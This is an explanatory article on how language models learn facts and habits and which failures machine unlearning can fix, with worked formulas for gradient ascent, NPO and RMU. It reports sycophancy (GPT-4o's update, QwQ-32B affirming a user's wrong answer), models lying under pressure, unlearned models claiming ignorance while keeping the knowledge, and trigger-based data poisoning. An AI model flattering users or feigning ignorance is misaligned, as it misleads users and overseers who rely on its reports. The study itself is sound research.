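# Which model failures can be removed by forgetting and which need new learning

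## How a language model acquires facts and habits

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It may give out information from its training text that nobody wanted it to repeat. It may also respond badly out of habit, such as by guessing when it should admit ignorance or agreeing with people who are mistaken. Developers can try to make the model forget something, which is the aim of a field called machine unlearning, or they can train it to do something better. The right choice depends a good deal on how the fault got into the model.

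### Pretraining

The working part of a language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Before training, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish.

Developers then run a huge amount of text through the model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training algorithm calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p falls toward zero. The algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, then moves on to more text. OpenAI's *Why language models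 hallucinate* (2025) stresses that nothing in this procedure labels a statement as true or false; the model is trained only on examples of fluent language.

This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training record of a family of models, including the data. The larger model, which has 32 billion weights, was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of text. Pretraining and two shorter rounds of similar training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialized chips, and everything afterward took about nine days.

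A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. If many pages say that the last moonwalk took place in December 1972, training adjusts the weights to make "1972" more likely after "December" in that context, because this reduces the prediction error. The process is gradual. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chang and colleagues inserted fictional facts into the pretraining text at intervals. The model learned a little from each exposure and forgot some of it before the next.

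Repetition therefore matters a great deal. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured its effect in nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is entirely public. They took questions from two standard collections, searched 97 million documents for each answer, and used another model to check that the passages answered the question. A model with 1.9 billion weights was right about 1% of the time when the search found no supporting document, compared with 20% in one collection and 11% in the other when it found at least one. In models of this size and slightly larger, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for answers found in one to five. The smallest models, with about 560 million weights, recalled almost nothing however often the answer appeared, probably because they lacked capacity. This is a correlation, and facts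 that many pages repeat may also be easier to guess. But the near-total failure on absent answers is hard to explain unless most recalled facts come from the text.

### Post-training

A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good responses. They may then have people compare responses and train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. This is one form of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward and penalty. In another form, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

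Training by reward strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, including behavior the developer didn't intend. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

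Post-training changes how a model behaves, but it is less clear whether it adds much to what the model knows. The influential "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. As evidence, they turned a base model into a strong instruction follower with only 1,000 examples. Critics answered that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more examples.

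Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were partly talking past each other, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "abilities". They propose a measure instead. The complexity of a task, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it can use that model's weights:

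C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the score, θ the weights and P the program, which may contain training examples, a few extra weights or only a prompt. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers built short programs in various ways and measured those. Some strong results took only 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph. Base models could also perform well, but getting the most out of them could take megabytes or gigabytes, while much shorter programs were enough after post-training. On this account, pretraining makes an ability possible to reach, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not the recall of facts.

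Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used causal tracing to locate facts inside base models and their post-trained versions. They ran a true statement through a model, such as one placing Paris in France, and then a false one that differed only in its subject, with Seattle in place of Paris. They then reran the false statement repeatedly, each time copying in the internal state from the true statement at one layer and one token, and measured how far the model's output moved from "false" toward "true". A large shift marked a location that carried the fact. For Llama 3.1, the maps of these locations before and after post-training were very similar, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. However, the internal pattern associated with refusing harmful requests did change.

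The test scores in *Olmo 3* are consistent with this. Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the final 32-billion-weight model, the score for following precise instructions rose from 37.0 to 68.1, and the safety score from 64.8 to 83.6. The score on PopQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 33.1 to 37.0 and then fell to 30.9.

Roughly speaking, pretraining supplies most of a model's facts and post-training most of its habits. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developers' report on a base model, describes later gaps in factual knowledge as difficult to fill with limited compute, but does not say that filling them is impossible. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens lines of reasoning the base model already has, but can widen them if it continues long enough. Post-training can also store new errors. *LLMs Memorize Their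 Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models memorized false statements they had generated themselves.

### Why a fact has no row to delete

Each training example slightly changes a great many of a model's weights, and later examples change the same weights again. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly pick out and delete one training example from the weights, because individual weights have no readable meaning. In a database, by contrast, an administrator can delete the row containing a phone number and leave every other row as it was.

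A fact can be hard to remove even when we know roughly where the model stores it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarizes research that locates factual associations in one type of layer, but also research showing that a model fine-tuned on "A is B" does not thereby learn "B is A". So a model may learn what a person would call one fact as several separate associations, and weakening one may leave the others intact. Facts are also scattered through the training text. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) gives the example of the statement that Biden is the US president, which appeared in news articles, books and casual messages in many different wordings. Liu also asks whether a model that forgets Joe Biden should forget the color of Biden's cat.

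Unlike the model, the training text can be edited like a database. A developer can delete the offending documents and train a new model on the rest. For the larger Olmo 3 model, each batch of deletions would require another 47 days of pretraining, followed by post-training. Even then, the new model might produce something close to what the developer removed. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man could still generate a figure resembling him, because models combine what they have learned into things that were not in their training data.

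Most unlearning methods for language models therefore adjust the existing weights, and they commonly work with two collections of examples. The forget set contains the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set contains examples on which the model should go on behaving as before. If the target is a private phone number, the forget set might hold the pages that print it, and the retain set other text about the same person and the same town. The second collection is there because the weights are shared: a change that makes the number less likely can easily damage nearby knowledge as well. (The strict standard of success is a match with a model that never trained on the forget set.)

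### Guessing, abstaining and confidence

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In an example from OpenAI, a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong dates when asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher who studies hallucinations.

The chatbot could have abstained, meaning declined to answer because it did not know. A model's record on factual questions should therefore show how often it answers correctly, answers wrongly and abstains. On a test called SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

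Calibration is how closely the confidence a model states or implies matches how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates this with the usual example of a weather forecast. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A model that answers 100 questions, claims 90% confidence each time, and gets 60 right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. It can close this gap by learning enough to get 30 more answers right, or by learning to say 60%. The second change adds no knowledge and leaves the model wrong just as often, but users can tell how far to rely on it.

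Bad calibration shows only across many answers, because a single wrong answer given with 90% confidence may be one of the ten in a hundred expected to be wrong. A model may also acquire bad calibration differently from a wrong fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cite evidence that base models tend to be fairly well calibrated, while Du and colleagues cite work in which post-trained models were overconfident by comparison.

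### Four failures

A model may recite a private person's phone number because the number appeared in its pretraining text. Bogen and colleagues note that models memorize a portion of that text almost word for word.

Another model explains hazardous biology to someone who should not have that information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. The information is dangerous because it is accurate. The model probably learned it from many papers and textbooks, whereas it might learn a phone number from a single page.

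A user asks a third model for a stranger's birthday, and it gives a date. That birthday may never have appeared in the training text, but the model has learned what birthdays look like well enough to produce a convincing one.

In the last case, the model endorses a user's false claim that it would reject if asked neutrally. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) documents this in QwQ-32B. The model gave the right answer when asked plainly. When instructed to please the user, it restated the right answer in its written reasoning but then chose to affirm the user's wrong guess. The correct fact was available throughout, so a missing or mistaken fact cannot explain the error.

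To repair these models, a developer has to decide whether each fault lies in stored content, a habit learned in training, or an ability the model never acquired, and then which of the four faults forgetting can fix.

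## Telling stored content, a learned habit and a missing ability apart

Stored content is specific information that a model learned from identifiable training text, such as a fact, a passage or a body of technical knowledge. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many questions, including ones the model has never seen. A learned habit is a bad disposition that the model learned in training, such as agreeing with a mistaken user. A missing ability is a good disposition that the model lacks, such as saying "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer.

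### Three tests

Researchers have no agreed procedure for sorting failures into these kinds. The three tests here are provisional and combine distinctions that several groups made for other purposes.

1. Deletion: would retraining without some identifiable set of documents end the failure?
2. Replacement: is it enough that the bad output stops, or must a particular good output, one that varies with what the model knows, take its place?
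3. New questions: does the failure recur on questions the model has never seen?

The deletion test uses the same standard as unlearning in the strict sense, which requires the model to match one retrained without the deleted data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for that sense, because many requests to make a model forget something don't specify any documents. If a company wants its model to forget how to make a bomb, someone has to make a policy decision about whether the model should withhold only step-by-step instructions or a lot of ordinary chemistry too, because the training data can't settle that question.

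For the deletion test, "documents" include post-training material such as example replies and user ratings, but not scoring rules. If developers reward guessing on every question and some questions are deleted, the rule still applies to the rest.

The replacement test asks what a repair has to supply. If a model leaks a phone number, almost any harmless reply will do instead. But a model that refused all questions about birthdays would be no use for the birthdays it knows. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule that makes the point exact. They choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and abstaining scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

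p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

A model should therefore answer when p, its chance of being right, is greater than τ and abstain when p is smaller. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a mistake loses 0.85, so a model with a 70% chance of being right should abstain. The right reply to the same question can differ between models, and can change for one model after it learns the answer, so no fixed list of good outputs can cover every case.

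The new-questions test separates stored content from learned habits. A leaked number affects only what the model says about one person, whereas a model that invents birthdays will do it for almost anyone obscure. It can be hard to know what a model has seen because few developers publish their training text, but a tester can get around this by asking about people who do not exist.

### Eight failures

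| Failure | Would deletion and retraining end it? | Is it enough that the output stops? | Does it recur on new questions? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaked phone number | Yes, if every copy goes | Yes | No | Stored content |
| Hazardous protocols | Largely, if someone can say which documents count | Yes | Partly, since the model can combine what it knows | Stored content, shading into a skill |
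| A popular misconception | Yes, if every repetition goes | No, the user needs the true answer | No | Stored content that needs correcting |
| An invented birthday | No | No, the model should answer if it knows and abstain if it does not | Yes | Missing ability |
| Miscounted letters | No | No, the user needs the right count | Yes | Missing ability |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | Possibly, if particular ratings or examples taught it | Only in part | Yes | Learned habit |
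| Inflated confidence | Doubtful | No, stated confidence must follow accuracy | Yes | Learned habit, missing ability or both |
| A reasoning skill derived from unauthorized data | Yes, if the skill depends on that data | Yes, but on every problem of that type | Yes | Disposition with a deletable source |

Even the phone number, the clearest case, is complicated. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still give the right answer if the same information appears in documents that nobody deleted, or may give a plausible wrong answer because the evidence is gone. A developer who deletes every page with the real number could end up with a model that makes one up. That would solve the privacy problem but show that the model never had the ability to abstain.

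Hazardous protocols are harder to delete because the facts depend on one another. A model that can reason may work out a dangerous fact from two harmless ones it has kept. The developer must then either delete some of the harmless science or accept that deletion will be incomplete.

A popular misconception can, in principle, be traced to all the pages that repeat it. Stopping the model from stating it is not enough, because the user wants the truth instead. But a developer can write the correct answer in advance because it is the same for every model, whereas in teaching abstention the right reply depends on the model.

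### Wrong but sincere

*Representation Engineering* (2023) calls a model truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true. A model that repeats a misconception is therefore not truthful, but it may still be honest if the misconception is what it learned.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that measures honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement and record what it states, S. They also ask about the same proposition neutrally, three times, to find out what it believes, B. If T is the truth, the model is accurate when B = T. It lies when S ≠ B and it intends the listener to accept S. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers record that the model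 has no belief on the matter. (They do not check for intent separately. They wrote scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone.)

None of the leading models Ren and colleagues report on was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, but the difference between these correlations matters more here than the scores. Models trained with more compute had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less likely to stand by them under pressure. Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty probably depends on design decisions and fine-tuning, as one would expect of a disposition.

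Scale affected misconceptions differently. Ren and colleagues note that scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions, at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated common errors more often. Still larger models did better. The early fall makes sense if models were learning the errors from the web along with everything else.

Agreeing with a mistaken user is often a failure of honesty, as it was in QwQ-32B. Deleting the tendency to agree might help, since OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o episode partly on its use of user ratings. But a model that merely stopped agreeing would contradict users who were right, so it must still accept good corrections while resisting bad ones. Where the model already has the correct answer, removing the tendency to agree may be enough for it to give that answer, which makes sycophancy a more promising target for forgetting than inventing birthdays.

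### Not knowing and not saying so

*Representation Engineering* divides false statements into capability failures, where the model expresses an incorrect belief, and dishonesty, where it does not convey what it believes. An invented birthday fits neither group very well, because a model that gives three different dates for the same birthday, as in OpenAI's example, probably has no belief about the date.

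*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more useful division for this case. It says an honest model needs both self-knowledge, the ability to recognize what it knows and what it doesn't, and self-expression, the ability to convey faithfully what it knows. The invented birthday could come from a failure of either. If nothing inside the model marks the date as a guess, training must create that signal. If the signal exists but the model gives the date anyway, training need only connect the signal to the words "I don't know". The survey also counts catering to a user's views as a failure of self-expression, which makes sycophancy more similar to some invented answers than it looks.

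*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) provides early evidence that models can assess their own knowledge. Large models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and training could teach them to predict which questions they would get right. These predictions were less well calibrated on subjects outside that training. The researchers still hoped to extend this calibration to ordinary written answers.

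Experiments on forgetting show that what a model says it knows can differ from what it knows. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied nine unlearning methods to models and then asked them about the material they were supposed to have lost. Models trained to reply "I don't know" often did so, but they still had the knowledge and kept picking the right answers in multiple-choice tests. A method called RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the material to be forgotten, removed the knowledge much more effectively. But when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, one RMU-treated model made up a description.

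Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as an extra option in the multiple-choice test, and some damaged models chose it often. The researchers then replaced it with "I like the weather in California" in the same position. A model that chooses this sentence about as often as it chose "I don't know" is responding to the position or the format. When the researchers shuffled the options, the inflated rates of choosing the extra option fell toward chance. Choosing "I don't know" is therefore poor evidence of self-knowledge on its own, and a repair has to make that choice depend on whether the model can answer the question.

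Models that miscount letters need different training from models that get birthdays wrong. In May 2025 OpenAI asked several models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models went as high as 7. Letter counts follow a rule, so a model that learns to count can get words right that it has never seen. Birthdays follow no such rule, which is why OpenAI distinguishes errors of a poor model from errors about arbitrary facts. It also shows mathematically that a model can make errors even if its training text contains none. Learning other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out a stranger's, so the only general remedy is to teach it to say it doesn't know.

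Inflated confidence is the hardest of the eight failures to classify. Santosh Vempala, a coauthor of the OpenAI paper, argues that post-training destroys calibration when it penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. If so, overconfidence is a learned habit, but it comes from a scoring rule, so there is no set of documents to delete. Undoing that stage of training might restore the base model's better-calibrated probabilities. But users need the model to state its confidence in words, and it may never have learned to do that accurately, so a full repair could involve teaching that ability as well as removing the habit.

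### Skills with an unwanted source

The deletion test and the new-questions test usually give opposite results, because a failure that can be traced to identifiable documents is usually limited to their subject. The exception is derived capabilities, Yoon and colleagues' term for competences that plausibly come from training on the forget set but extend beyond its examples.

Suppose a company trains a model without permission on worked mathematical solutions from a competitor's model. The model gets better at mathematics, but the company must later remove the influence of that data. The company could train the model to refuse the original problems, and a test confined to those problems would show complete success. But the model would still have the mathematical skill it gained from the solutions. To detect this, the company has to give the model different problems and compare its results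 with those of a model that never trained on the solutions.

If a model retrained without the forget set is as good at mathematics as the original, the skill has other sources, and unlearning should preserve it. If the retrained model is worse, proper unlearning must make the original worse too. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that people may find this uncomfortable, because a forget set can be tied to abilities that everyone wants to keep. But a method that preserves a skill the data created has not removed the data's influence, even if the skill is useful.

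Data poisoning also produces a disposition that can be traced to an exact list of documents. An attacker plants examples that teach a model to misbehave, for instance whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Pawelczyk and colleagues, cited by Yoon and colleagues, tested existing unlearning methods against several kinds of attack, using forget sets made up entirely of poisoned examples. The methods often failed to remove the behavior, so knowing which documents caused a disposition does not mean that current methods can undo it.

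### Whether knowing a fact is itself a disposition

A philosopher might object that this scheme assumes a doubtful picture of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes two rival accounts. Representationalists hold that believing something means having a representation of it in the mind, which memory can store and retrieve. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act and react in certain ways, such as agreeing when someone says it and being surprised if it turns out to be false.

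Gilbert Ryle gave a well-known dispositional account of knowledge and belief in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He held that words like "know" signify "abilities, tendencies or pronenesses to do" many different things (quoted in Longworth 2025, *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, the sentence "Jones believes the earth is round" covers an open-ended list of things Jones might infer, imagine, say or do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies such theories to language agents and finds that almost all the theories of belief it considers suggest that these systems can have beliefs.

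On this view, stored content looks like one more disposition. A model that knows a phone number is disposed to recite it, complete it, recognize it and perhaps infer a town from the area code.

The objection may well be right about knowledge, but the sorting depends on what a repair must specify. A developer who wants to remove a phone number can write down the digits. The model may have many dispositions involving that number, but "do not give this out" describes the desired result for all of them. No comparable instruction would stop the model from inventing birthdays, because the right reply depends on what it knows about each person. Representationalists and dispositionalists can both accept this difference.

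Stored content and dispositions are not the same as Ryle's "knowing that" and "knowing how", though. Ryle used the latter two as technical terms and did not mean two kinds of mental state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. Its example is a puppy that has learned to sit on command. In this context, "the puppy knows how to sit when told" and "the puppy knows it should sit when told" mean the same thing.

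On Ryle's account, we do not conclude that John has forgotten French just because he answers badly when drunk or in a panic. Similarly, a model that fails to recite a number when asked directly may still have it stored. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which a paraphrase, another language or a manipulative prompt often recovered supposedly forgotten material. Testers therefore have to run more kinds of checks on knowledge that supports more kinds of behavior.

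### One wrong answer with several possible causes

The other objection is that observing a failure does not reveal its cause. Terven and colleagues observe that a wrong answer may be a familiar misconception rather than a random guess. An answer marked wrong may even be correct, if the list of accepted answers is incomplete. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a commonly used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it has more likely made something up than learned a false belief, and then leaves false beliefs out of consideration. This is a reasonable simplification, but it assumes the cause of the error, which is what a developer needs to find out.

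Suppose a model says that a singer was born on July 3, when the real date is in October. Its training data may have included a fan site with the wrong date, which would make the error stored content. The training data may have included no date at all, and the model guessed because it lacks the ability to abstain. Or the model may have repeated a date the user suggested, which is a learned habit. The same false answer can have a different cause on different occasions, so the tests apply to the cause.

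A developer can search the training text, which may turn up the fan site. Asking again without the user's suggestion will show whether the model was only being agreeable. Asking several times also helps, because an invented date is likely to change, unlike a memorized one. None of these checks is conclusive. Terven and colleagues note that detection methods that rely on agreement between answers can miss consistent errors, and a model might also give the same invented date every time.

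A large set of wrong answers will probably include errors from all three causes. A repair that cuts the number of errors by a third may have removed all the errors from one cause and none from the others.

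## What forgetting methods ask of a model

Developers use "unlearning" for any method, applied after training, that aims to make a model lose specified content or behavior. Most such methods for language models do not meet the strict standard. They also differ in how fully they specify what the model should do in place of the unwanted output.

### The retraining baseline

Let D be the training data and F the forget set. The retraining baseline is the model a developer would get by training on D without F. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different models, and the definition has to compare distributions of possible models. Let Θ_R be a model drawn at random from those that training without F could produce, and let Θ′ be the model that comes out of the unlearning method. On the definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, unlearning is exact if, for every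 D and every F,

distribution of Θ′ = distribution of Θ_R

Retraining from scratch meets this standard automatically, but methods that need less compute rarely can. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that matching the retrained model on a finite set of prompts would not show that a method meets the standard.

Most researchers therefore accept an approximate version, in which the distance between the two distributions must stay below some tolerance. They can measure the distance between weights or between behaviors, as long as they measure it from the retraining baseline. One common version comes from the mathematics of privacy. For every set S of possible models, it requires that

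Pr(Θ′ ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(Θ_R ∈ S) + δ

and that the same hold with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, then whatever property an inspector looks for, the unlearned model is at most about 10.5% likelier to have it than the retrained one.

Yoon and colleagues argue that most "unlearning" of language models pursues other goals, such as making certain outputs unlikely, editing facts or training refusals. The usual tests encourage this. WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, counts lower accuracy as success and does not compare the result with a retrained model. TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, includes that comparison, but several later studies left it out and only checked whether the model had stopped giving the right answers. By that measure, a model that refuses every question does very well and might beat a retrained model, which may still get some answers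 partly right.

Retraining a frontier model for every request is too expensive, so Yoon and colleagues suggest a stand-in for the retrained model, such as a copy saved before F entered training. This works for data added late, during post-training. It is much less useful for a fact that appears throughout pretraining, since a copy saved before the fact first appeared would hardly be a language model. Yoon and colleagues also accept that keeping a model from disclosing something is often a good enough aim, and object only to calling this forgetting.

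### Two histories and one target

The usual methods may be unable to meet the strict standard even approximately. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set. (A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights increases a loss fastest.) These methods ignore the order in which the model learned its data. The paper shows that when they are applied to two models trained on the same data in different orders, the two cannot, in general, both end up matching a single retrained model.

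They prove this for linear regression with more parameters than data points, trained in two stages. If Δ₀ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, then after t steps of unlearning by gradient ascent the difference is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the step size and the inputs in the forget set. Each step stretches the part of the difference that those inputs can detect and leaves the rest alone. The gap between the models' predictions therefore ends up growing exponentially. Once they are more than twice the permitted distance apart, they cannot both be within that distance of the same target.

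There is no such proof for language models, so Yu and colleagues ran experiments on Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in sequence, changing the position of one of them, a collection of refusals, between runs. Then they made each model unlearn the refusals. In some models, the resulting change in accuracy on a mathematics test differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last.

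The result does not cover methods that use a retain set, prepare for deletion during training, or come with certified guarantees. It also assumes that both models should match the same retrained baseline. If retraining repeats each model's own order of stages, models with different histories have different baselines. A long run of gradient ascent would still fail, because the gap between the models grows without limit while the baselines stay fixed. But over the few steps that developers usually take, a gap between two models does not prove that either has missed its own baseline.

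### Pushing an answer down

Most methods that adjust the weights minimize a combined loss, which Xu and colleagues write roughly as

λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r

L_f does the forgetting, L_r maintains performance on the retain set, and the two λs set the balance. The methods differ mainly in L_f.

In gradient ascent, L_f is log p(y | x), averaged over the forget set, where y is the unwanted answer to prompt x. This is the ordinary training penalty with its sign reversed. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training can always reduce L_f further. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that an answer whose probability is already close to zero can still produce a full-sized gradient, which continues to damage the model. In a TOFU example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model that had undergone gradient ascent was asked what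 a fictional author's parents did for a living, and it replied "always always always" at great length. The reply scored zero, the best possible score, on all three measures of remembered content. Gradient ascent makes certain strings unlikely without specifying what should replace them or when to stop.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) deals with the stopping problem. It adapts a method of preference training in which the model sees a good and a bad response to each prompt. Zhang and colleagues keep only the bad one. If p is the current probability of the unwanted answer and p₀ its probability before unlearning, the loss is

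L_f = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

The weight starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, so the method makes little further change to answers the model has already forgotten.

Zhang and colleagues tested several methods for removing 10% of the TOFU authors from a model. Only NPO with a retain term produced answers that a statistical test could not clearly distinguish from the retrained model's, though this doesn't show that the answers match. The model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences of the usual form but got the details wrong. Under the strict definition, this can count as success, since a retrained model might also invent details.

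### Scrambling, replacing and refusing

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's internal state. As *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) describes it, the developer chooses one layer and trains the model so that text from the forget set produces random vectors there, while text from the retain set produces the same state as before. In simplified form, the loss is

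‖h(x_f) − r‖² + λ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h is the state at that layer, h₀ the state before unlearning, r a random vector, and x_f and x_r are texts from the two sets. So RMU does have a target, but the target is a meaningless internal state. The loss does not determine which words the model will produce from it, which may be why the RMU-treated model that Gu and colleagues asked about Vioxx made up a description.

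Another approach, target-based training, is to choose a replacement answer ỹ and train the model to give it, using the ordinary loss L_f = −log p(ỹ | x). Knowledge editing has the same goal but makes more targeted changes to the weights. Target-based training works well for correcting a popular misconception, because the replacement is true. If the aim is to hide a fact, however, a plausible replacement will be false, and the model learns to state a falsehood. Choosing a replacement also doesn't settle which related answers should change. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital.

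A developer can use the same loss with "I don't know" as the replacement. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) calls this "targeted" unlearning because it specifies a refusal as the response, and calls methods that don't specify a response "untargeted". Targeted training specifies how the model should respond to questions in the forget set, but not which other questions should get the same response. Zhang and colleagues observed models trained this way answering "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

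Researchers disagree about how to classify these methods. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort them by intention. They count gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, because both are meant to reverse training, and count RMU and "I don't know" training as suppression. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, because both act on the probabilities of outputs. For deciding what a method can repair, it is more useful to classify it by what its loss specifies. Suppression then means any training or intervention that makes certain outputs less likely without specifying what should replace them. By this definition, gradient ascent and NPO are suppression, and "I don't know" training is target-based.

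### Where the probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so if one answer becomes less likely, another must become more likely. Suppose a model answers a question with A at probability 0.70, B at 0.20, C at 0.08 and "don't know" at 0.02. If a developer could delete only A, the other three would keep their proportions. Dividing each by their total, 0.30, gives 0.667 for B, 0.267 for C and 0.067 for "don't know". *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) derives the same rule for the second most likely word and warns that this word may be a synonym of the one the developer wanted to remove.

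Gradient ascent favors the runner-up even more. A model gives each possible output a score z, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

If the logits could move freely, one step against log p_A with step size η would change them as follows:

Δz_A = −η(1 − p_A)

Δz_j = +η p_j for every other answer j

So each remaining answer's logit rises in proportion to that answer's own probability. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same pattern for a slightly different loss, which multiplies every change by p_A. With η = 1, the first step raises B's logit by 0.20 and that of "don't know" by only 0.02. B began 10 times as likely as "don't know" and is now about 12 times as likely. Repeating the step gives these results:

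| | A | B | C | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| A deleted, the rest renormalized | 0 | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.067 |
| After 1 gradient step | 0.596 | 0.281 | 0.100 | 0.023 |
| After 3 gradient steps | 0.243 | 0.598 | 0.133 | 0.026 |
| After 5 gradient steps | 0.017 | 0.908 | 0.064 | 0.010 |

Clean deletion would have more than tripled the probability of "don't know", but five gradient steps cut it in half. B's logit rises fastest, and as B becomes more probable, its logit rises even faster. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and explains that raising the most probable alternative is the most efficient way to lower the target's probability. In this example, NPO would follow roughly the same path in smaller and smaller steps, because its shrinking weight multiplies the whole gradient.

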